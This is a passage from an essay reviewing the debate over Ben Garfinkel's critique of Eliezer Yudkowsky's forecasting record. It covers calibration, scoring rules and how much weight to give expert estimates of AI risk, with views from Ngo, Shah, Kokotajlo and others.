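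### Old examples and chosen examples

The clearest misses, about nanotechnology and an early AGI, do meet that test, but Yudkowsky made those predictions when he was about 20. Habryka compared using them to digging up someone's old school essays. He said that as a teenager he had believed any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode in a given year, and that the only difference was that Yudkowsky had been virtuous enough to write his opinions down. Another commenter found the comparison unfair because plenty of people in effective altruism are taken seriously at 20.

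Garfinkel didn't accept it either. A schoolboy's view of nuclear power is usually something he picked up from other people. Yudkowsky had thought hard about nanotechnology, reached an unusual conclusion, and helped to found an organisation because of it. That conclusion also closely resembled his present one, that a new technology will soon kill everyone. Bensinger counted the founding in Yudkowsky's favour, saying that acting on an unusual belief is better than holding it and doing nothing. That may be true, but it concerns Yudkowsky's character. His effort makes the failed prediction more informative about his forecasting, because it shows what he concluded when he was trying.

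Habryka also cited Yudkowsky's disavowal of his early work. One commenter replied that disavowing a view doesn't erase a bad prediction, and another that if Yudkowsky gets to disavow his mistakes, so does everyone else. They are right that the mistakes still count in his track record, but disavowal can affect how much we trust his later forecasts. We would trust him less if he had said that he was merely unlucky and would make the same forecast again. Garfinkel agreed that the main question was whether Yudkowsky had visibly learned from the mistakes.

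Garfinkel used old material because forecasts about transformative technologies take decades to resolve. One commenter thought it counted in Yudkowsky's favor that a critic had to go back 15 years to find good examples. Another replied that this depends on how many checkable predictions Yudkowsky has made since then.

The selection of Garfinkel's examples is a bigger problem than their age. A commenter under *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* imagined a woman, Alice, whom everyone considers extremely moral. Someone hires an investigator to find as many bad things as possible that Alice has done, and publishes the list. Everyone already assumed she had done some bad things, so a reader who expected a worse list should think better of her. To learn anything from the list, the reader needs to know how hard the investigator looked, what he would have found about other people, and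 how much good Alice has done.

In a footnote, Garfinkel granted that cherry-picking is normally bad, even when the author admits to it, but he hoped it was fair when writing about someone who is already very highly respected and often draws attention to his own successes. This defence works for readers who thought Yudkowsky was almost never wrong, but not for those who already assumed he had made some bad calls over a quarter of a century.

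After the discussion, Garfinkel explained how he had chosen the examples. A few years earlier, he had read old white papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the field's history. He got the impression that a dramatic and confident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career, and that these beliefs had either failed or come to look overconfident. He kept meeting people who thought Yudkowsky's record was exceptionally good, so he made some notes, and after "Death with Dignity" he decided to publish. He meant to present the main belief from each stage, and picked the ones that came to mind. Then he realised that he couldn't show they were the main ones, and that he might want to add more flattering cases. He didn't want to spend the time on a full survey, so he dropped the claim that the examples were representative and called them cherry-picked.

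This frank account shows that the examples illustrate Garfinkel's impression but don't test it. It also gave some support to Habryka's side of the argument, because a commenter pointed out that the two clear misses both come from the same very early stage.

Yudkowsky has also underestimated AI progress at least once. He has written that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered Go, and that he lost money betting against the speed of its progress. Bensinger also suspected that in 2010 or 2014 Yudkowsky expected AGI later than most effective altruists who worried about it. Neither Garfinkel nor his critics attempted a proper test of Yudkowsky's track record, which would collect predictions from him and comparable writers by a rule fixed in advance.

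### Early warnings and calibration

When a commenter asked what Yudkowsky had got right, the main answer was that he took AI risk seriously when almost nobody else did. Gwern similarly argued that if people who moved somewhat away from Yudkowsky's views count against him, the much larger number who moved toward them should count for him.

Garfinkel replied with a hypothetical in which someone in 2020 gives a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invades Ukraine, most people raise their own estimates, but these stay much closer to 0% than to 50%. The forecaster may have had valuable insights that others missed, but the fact that others moved toward the 50% estimate doesn't show that the forecaster was better calibrated than they were.

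The logarithmic score is a standard way of grading forecasts. A forecaster who gave probability p to what actually happened loses −log₂(p) bits, so a smaller loss is better. In Garfinkel's story, the person who gave the warning put the chance of war at 50%, so he loses 1 bit whether or not there is a war. If the other people end up at 5%, they lose about 0.07 bits if there is no war and 4.3 if there is. The score depends only on the outcome and the probabilities, so a forecaster gets no credit when other people move closer to his view.

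Kokotajlo preferred to compare Yudkowsky with the physicist Leo Szilard. By his account, Szilard wrongly predicted that the Nazis would win the war, but he saw several years before anyone else that there would be an atomic bomb and that it would endanger all of humanity. The comparison is a good argument for listening to people who spot things early, but the bomb was built, while it is still unknown whether AI will kill everyone. Another commenter warned against treating agreement among many smart people as a prediction that had come true. He added that a person biased toward expecting doom might be more likely to find a neglected danger because he spends more time looking for one. Kokotajlo thinks that Yudkowsky is and always has been overconfident, so his view is closer to Garfinkel's than the two analogies suggest.

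Kokotajlo also tried to give Yudkowsky credit for a 1999 forecast that critics count as a miss, which put the takeoff of a self-improving AI in 2020. He guessed that the forecast implied a probability of about 15% for a takeoff between 2025 and 2030, and that even the more sensible people of the time would have said about 1%. If the takeoff does happen in those years, Yudkowsky would lose 2.7 bits on a logarithmic score, while they would lose 6.6.

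But the 15% is Kokotajlo's number. Yudkowsky gave only a year, and a critic could reconstruct a much worse forecast from the earlier dates his institute guessed in 2001. This is why it matters that forecasters state their probabilities beforehand.

Bets avoid much of this trouble because both sides have to agree on the terms. Jotto999 praised Yudkowsky for betting with Caplan and noted that he had also agreed to a bet with Christiano. A single bet is weak evidence of who forecasts better, though a long series can be decisive. Suppose one person gives an event 8%, another gives it 16%, and it happens. They lose 3.6 and 2.6 bits, a difference of one bit, so an observer who had trusted them equally should now favor the second by two to one. If the event doesn't happen, the first person comes out ahead by only 0.13 bits. Ten independent results that each favored the same person by one bit would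 raise the odds to about a thousand to one.

### Forecasts that nobody survives to confirm

One commenter under *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* argued that we shouldn't hold it against Yudkowsky that nanotechnology didn't kill everyone, because nobody would be here to notice if it had. On this view, humanity's survival can't be evidence for or against a prediction of extinction.

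Another commenter replied with a story in which terrorists have tied you up with your friend Eli. Eli is 99% sure that a device across the room is a bomb with a 50% chance of going off each minute and killing you both. Twelve hours pass and nothing happens. Eli then says he's pretty sure there is a bomb in the light fixture too, and the commenter asks whether you should believe him.

Most people would say no, and the ordinary rules of probability support that answer. If Eli is right about the device, the chance of surviving ten minutes is 1 in 1,024. If there is no bomb, survival is certain. Someone who starts out 99% sure that Eli is right should be only about 9% sure after ten minutes and about 0.01% sure after twenty. Your survival is evidence against his claim because it was much more likely if there is no bomb, even though you could never have observed your own death.

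The first commenter accepted this ("oops, I think") but was still uneasy about the incentives. Eli has no reason to bet on the bomb, because he can't collect if he wins. The same is true of reputation, because people can only check a forecaster's score if they survive. A forecaster who cared only about her score would therefore always put the chance of extinction at zero. One who honestly reports a 10% risk will score slightly worse than that whenever anyone checks, even if 10% is exactly right.

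The loss is small for moderate forecasts, though, and grows quickly with confidence. A person who gives 50% to extinction by some date loses 1 bit if the date passes safely. At 99% the loss is 6.6 bits, and at 99.99%, the highest figure that commenters attributed to Yudkowsky, it is 13.3. He could lose that much only if he named a date. Without one, his forecast is compatible with every year that people survive, and the best available check is to ask him which earlier steps he expects people to live to see.

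## How much a record should change the weight given to someone's judgement

A reader who accepts every miss on Garfinkel's list still has to decide how much weight to give Yudkowsky's judgement. Suppose ten advisers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and an eleventh puts it at 95%. A simple average is about 18%, but giving the eleventh adviser half of the total weight raises it to about 53%. Several of Garfinkel's critics agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident and still thought people should give him a lot of weight.

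### From a mixed record to equal weight

Garfinkel's argument in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* has four premises:

- People who are new to a subject should give some weight to those who have studied it for years.
- Yudkowsky has a claim to extra weight, because he has probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else and developed many of the early arguments.
- His record counts against him, because he has repeatedly made dramatic, overconfident predictions and hasn't clearly learned from them.
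- The bad record at least cancels out the long study and the early insight.

Garfinkel concludes that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established alignment researchers. That still leaves him some influence. In the example above, giving the eleventh adviser equal weight raises the reader's estimate from 10% to 18%.

The argument depends mostly on its last premise, which Garfinkel hardly defended. He admitted this after the discussion, writing that it would be fair to call his central thesis "importantly under-supported" by the post. He said he should have either defended it properly or presented the examples as "some evidence" about how reliable Yudkowsky's estimates are.

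Garfinkel still believed the conclusion, and he now gave reasons why a pioneer may be a poor judge of his own idea. The pioneer may be attached to it. He may have reached it early because he was too confident and went beyond the evidence. And people who first resisted an idea and later accepted it have shown that they can change their minds, which the pioneer may never have had to do. Garfinkel's example of such a person was Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy, who publicly dismissed AI risk, came to take it seriously, and then wrote about why he had been slow to do so.

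Gwern counted the same history in Yudkowsky's favour, because Karnofsky had moved toward his view. Garfinkel agreed that it counted for something, but didn't think it was a reason to trust Yudkowsky's risk estimates more than Karnofsky's today. Garfinkel's reasons for discounting a pioneer's confidence are good, but we can't work out from them how large the discount should be. He also thought that people should defer somewhat more to pioneers, other things being equal, so his claim that the reasons for and against extra deference cancel out is a judgement call.

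Some of the early insight also belongs to Bostrom. One commenter found a mailing-list exchange from December 1998 in which Yudkowsky argued for letting a superintelligent AI choose its own morality. Bostrom replied that an AI could be highly intelligent without having any motive to act morally, which is now a standard premise of the case for AI risk. Another commenter pointed out that Bostrom also drew on Yudkowsky, since a chapter of *Superintelligence* uses terms and arguments from Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate.

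Garfinkel also wanted to separate reliability from influence. He imagined that Yudkowsky had written everything but published nothing, and that a freak magnetic storm had then put the same ideas into his readers' heads. Yudkowsky would have had no influence, but his beliefs would have been just as accurate. A commenter objected that Yudkowsky published the ideas because he thought they were important, and that he deserves credit for being right about that. This seems true, but it gives us much more reason to trust his sense of what to work on than his view on whether the chance of doom is 5% or 99%.

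### Ngo's objection

Ngo called Garfinkel's conclusion "transparently false". He thought that Yudkowsky had proved to be one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very hard subject, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. He added that if a critic couldn't write a similar post about another researcher, it was almost always because that researcher had never made big claims. Hindsight also makes the early arguments look easier to invent than they were.

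Garfinkel replied that Yudkowsky could be an unusually innovative thinker without his probability estimates deserving unusual weight. He added that his readers already took AI risk seriously, so they now needed a good estimate of its size.

Ngo thought that this standard would reward the wrong people. Critics will find fewer bad predictions by someone who says little, or by someone who reports an all-things-considered view, which already allows for what everyone else thinks. Readers who give these people more weight end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring to others, and the few who think in public lose influence. He preferred to correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence, perhaps by halving his probabilities, and then give substantial weight to the corrected worldview.

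Shah pointed out a third option, which was to give substantial weight to Yudkowsky's actual worldview, without correction. He said he would be inclined to do this if he had no expertise in AI, and he thought Garfinkel was probably writing for people who were doing it. If so, Ngo's proposal would also require them to change their approach, and Garfinkel's examples would help them see why.

### Does a factor of two matter?

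Shah also thought Ngo was taking a researcher's point of view. A researcher mostly needs to know which ideas are worth pursuing. But a funder has to choose now between, say, preventing pandemics and working on AI, and that choice can depend on the probabilities.

Preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone is only worthwhile if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. Someone who puts AI doom at 99.99%, the figure Shah had heard for Yudkowsky, must divide the value of that work by 10,000. Someone who puts it at 50% divides by 2, so their valuations differ by a factor of 5,000. If the first person's estimate were 95% instead, the valuations would differ by a factor of 10, which is still enough to change how a budget is spent.

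Ngo replied that nobody should adopt one number from a worldview without the rest of it. Yudkowsky also seems to think that money can do very little about AI risk, so a funder who adopts both his number and that belief has much less reason to move money out of biosecurity. Shah answered that some spending would still be useful under Yudkowsky's worldview. For example, a funder could pay the relevant people millions of dollars to spend a week engaging seriously with the arguments, though Shah understood that Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to do it.

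Ngo then worked through another of Shah's examples, a proposed organisation to solve Yudkowsky's health problems so that he could do more research. Ngo assumed that its value depends mainly on whether a few key claims behind that research are correct. Suppose that Yudkowsky gives those claims 90% and Ngo gives them 10%. A funder who defers entirely to one or the other will see a ninefold difference in value. But Ngo thought that the realistic choice was between these two:

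- **No special deference.** The funder uses the view of the other researchers, who are all assumed to agree with Ngo, and gets 0.1.
- **Special deference with a correction.** The funder halves Yudkowsky's 90%, gives the result 30% of the weight, and gives the other researchers 70%. This comes to 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205.

So the organisation looks about twice as valuable with special deference as without it, which Ngo considered pretty low. (Without the correction, the second figure would be 0.34.)

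Shah thought Ngo's method was a crazy way to compare charities, and his objection seems correct. Suppose that one person is 70% sure that the advocates of deworming are right and another is 50% sure. By Ngo's method, their estimates of its value should differ by a factor of only 1.4. But that follows only if they agree on how much good deworming does if its advocates are right, and agree that it does none otherwise. Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about much more than the probability that he is right, including what all other alignment research is worth.

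Ngo proposed working out what each worldview would recommend and then finding a compromise between the recommendations, instead of combining probabilities. He gave Yudkowsky's worldview a weight of 15 or 20%, and an arbitrary critic well under 0.1%.

Shah restated this as a procedure of picking a panel of people, giving each a weight, and dividing resources among their recommendations in proportion to the weights. He thought it was reasonable, but said the weights would then matter a great deal. If a funder lowers one person's weight from 0.5 to 0.3, a fifth of the budget moves to the other people's recommendations.

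Ngo expected the worldviews to bargain, each trading influence over decisions it cared little about for influence over those it cared about most. A change in one worldview's weight might then matter little to the others. Shah disagreed, because every worldview needs money and people, and bargaining doesn't create more of either. Ngo said that extra money wouldn't change much in alignment, where nobody knew how to use more of it. Shah replied that the weights also determine how organisers introduce newcomers to the field, so raising Yudkowsky's weight from 10% to 20% would mean that twice as many newcomers start with his approach.

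Shah had the stronger argument on this point. Ngo himself had said earlier in the thread that doubling or halving the weight on Yudkowsky's opinions could make a significant difference. Ngo argued that small errors in someone's probabilities shouldn't determine that weight, so the remaining question between him and Shah was what should determine it.

### What to judge an expert by

Both men agreed that the ideal measure is how much good following someone's advice will do. Nobody can observe this in advance, so they discussed which substitutes to use and gave some of them rough scores out of ten.

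| Evidence about an expert | Ease of judging (Shah) | Link to future impact (Shah) | Ngo's view of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated beliefs | 5 | 3 | 3 if judged by whether they point in the right direction, 2 if judged by calibration |
| Coherence of the worldview | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Likely results of past advice | 1 | 7 | The best guide in principle |

Ngo gave calibration little weight because top experts are often badly calibrated even when they understand their field very well. He also thought that better calibration often wouldn't change the advice someone gives. People who give nanotechnology a 50% or a 90% chance of arriving within a decade will probably both recommend working on it. Someone with accurate beliefs can also give useless advice. Ngo imagined a version of the futurist Ray Kurzweil who correctly foresees that compute will drive AI progress but believes that nobody can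 influence the future. It would be a mistake to let him direct any resources, however good his forecasts.

Ngo and Shah disagreed most about coherence. Ngo thought the biggest successes often require a strong and consistent view of the world. Shah replied that almost everyone people treat as an expert is already coherent, and that plenty of popular science books are coherent but wrong. Ngo answered that experts often lose their coherence outside their usual subject, as machine learning researchers do when they talk about AGI.

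Ngo thought Yudkowsky's past advice was easy to judge, since his main effect had been to get people working on alignment much earlier. Shah agreed that this was probably good overall, but he had heard of several machine learning researchers who dismissed AI risk because Yudkowsky had put them off. He also wondered how many people would have taken up the problem without Yudkowsky, and whether his forceful rhetoric had led some people to work on the wrong parts of it.

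How much Yudkowsky's track record should count depends on what the reader wants from him. Someone looking for neglected research problems can overlook a lot of overconfidence. But Garfinkel was writing about risk estimates, which are less reliable when they come from a person who tends to say 90% when 45% would be closer.

### Combining advice instead of probabilities

About a month later, Richard Ngo (2022) turned his side of the exchange into a general theory in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*. He used a college application to show how averaging probabilities can go wrong. On one worldview, you will probably get into MIT but regret going, while on another, you will probably be rejected but would love it there.

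Suppose your chance of admission is 90% under the first worldview and 10% under the second, and your chance of being happy if you go is 10% under the first and 90% under the second. Your chance of getting in and being happy is then 9% under either worldview. But if you average the two probabilities for each question before multiplying, you get 50% × 50% = 25%, far more optimistic than either. If you instead work out what to do under each worldview separately, you conclude both times that you shouldn't put much effort into applying.

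Someone could avoid this by averaging only the final estimates of how good each option is. Ngo thought that approach would often fail too, because people with different values have no common unit for measuring what is good. He compared his alternative to a parliament in which each worldview gets votes according to how useful its advice seems, and uses them on the decisions that matter most to it.

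Ngo admitted that compromising between policies can be hard, and that people have much less data on how well someone's advice works out than on how well their predictions do. In practice, people may still have to judge worldviews mostly by their predictions. If so, Ngo wanted them to care more about whether the predictions were original and pointed the right way than about precise calibration. This is sensible, but anyone using the parliament still has to decide how many votes to give Yudkowsky, and his missed date for nanotechnology would remain some evidence for giving him fewer.

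Commenters on the LessWrong post *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* also discussed whether it would be better to extract Yudkowsky's model of the problem than to treat him as a black box that produces predictions or advice. But Christiano and most other alignment researchers make broad claims that contradict his, so anyone who tries to build one model from both sides' views will soon reach a contradiction that is hard to resolve. The two sides may still recommend almost entirely compatible policies.

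Participants in *ingroup deference*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, disagreed about whether useful overconfidence is an error. One argued that startup founders may benefit from being overconfident but are still overconfident. Another rejected the idea that all-things-considered probabilities are "right" and inside-view ones "wrong", because people should rarely use the former to make decisions. The first participant seems right. If 10% of similar companies succeed and a founder has no special reason to expect better, she is mistaken to put her chance of success at 90%, even if doing so helps her.

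To work out how much to defer to Yudkowsky, Ngo needed a theory of how ideal agents cooperate. He found this funny, because Yudkowsky was probably the person whose thinking on that subject he trusted most.

### Whom else to listen to

Kokotajlo thought Yudkowsky had been the best person in the world to defer to on AGI between about 2004 and 2014, though he later decided Bostrom had probably been slightly better. He put Yudkowsky in the top ten for the years since. But he advised people to move toward Yudkowsky's probabilities without adopting them, so that they would think "we're probably doomed" but not "99% chance of doom". He also warned that Yudkowsky doesn't seem to understand other people's positions well, so people should consider his criticisms of those positions without deferring to them.

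Splitting deference equally among Kokotajlo's top ten would give Yudkowsky a tenth of it, which in practice is close to Garfinkel's suggestion to give him no outsized weight compared with the next dozen people a reader might defer to. Another commenter, who didn't like Garfinkel's argument, agreed that a non-expert should rely on several well-chosen experts instead of the field's originator alone, and called this common sense.

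A portfolio also has problems. Garfinkel thought that an average over everyone who had studied the question might run too high, since people who find AI frightening are more likely to spend years on it. The members' views may also not be independent. One commenter pointed to Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, who entered the field much later than Yudkowsky and reached about the same probability of doom for about the same reasons. Another replied that Soares was unlikely to have become director unless he agreed. The first commenter said he was relying on Soares's ability and years of research, not his job. Soares's ability and research are a reason to give him some weight, but two people who work closely together and use nearly the same model shouldn't count as two separate confirmations.

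### Judging the person or the arguments

Some commenters thought that Garfinkel shouldn't have written about Yudkowsky's record. Habryka would have preferred a post about three points on which Garfinkel disagrees with Yudkowsky, with arguments for each. Another commenter was surprised that the forum's rules allowed the post. He wanted people to feel free to be confidently wrong without others judging all their later arguments by that mistake. He feared that otherwise fewer people would risk their time on speculative ideas.

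Garfinkel answered that people form their views partly by weighing arguments and partly by deferring to other people, so they need to discuss track records as well. If he had ten hours to form an opinion on a use of nanotechnology, he wouldn't spend them learning chemistry, and he would certainly want to know the views of people who had studied the question. He was writing mainly for readers who had followed the AI debate a little, which he thought included most people in the existential risk community. Any record should matter less to someone who has studied the arguments more deeply.

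The two groups are less distinct than this suggests. As one commenter pointed out, people may read the arguments on both sides and then defer to Yudkowsky on how to weigh them, because of his status, confidence, or references to complicated models he doesn't always explain. Such readers would sincerely say that the arguments had persuaded them.

Bensinger, who gave more weight to people's arguments than to their forecasts, wanted less deference in general. He thinks effective altruists start too few new projects, and base too many of the ones they do start on what the movement's leaders tell them instead of on their own models of the world. Yudkowsky has similarly written that the field needs people who could have produced, unprompted, his list of reasons for expecting disaster.

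Yudkowsky's harshness may work against this. When he published that list in June 2022, a mathematics graduate student wrote out his disagreements but kept them private until Christiano posted many of the same ones. The student said this was mainly because a proper post would have taken too much work, but also because he was about to start a career in alignment and worried about his reputation. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would keep such a list private, and urged people who disagreed to speak up. Several commenters replied that his harshness toward other people's ideas was part of why they didn't. If they are right, a newcomer who goes by what people say in public will see more agreement with Yudkowsky than there is, and may give him more weight as a result.
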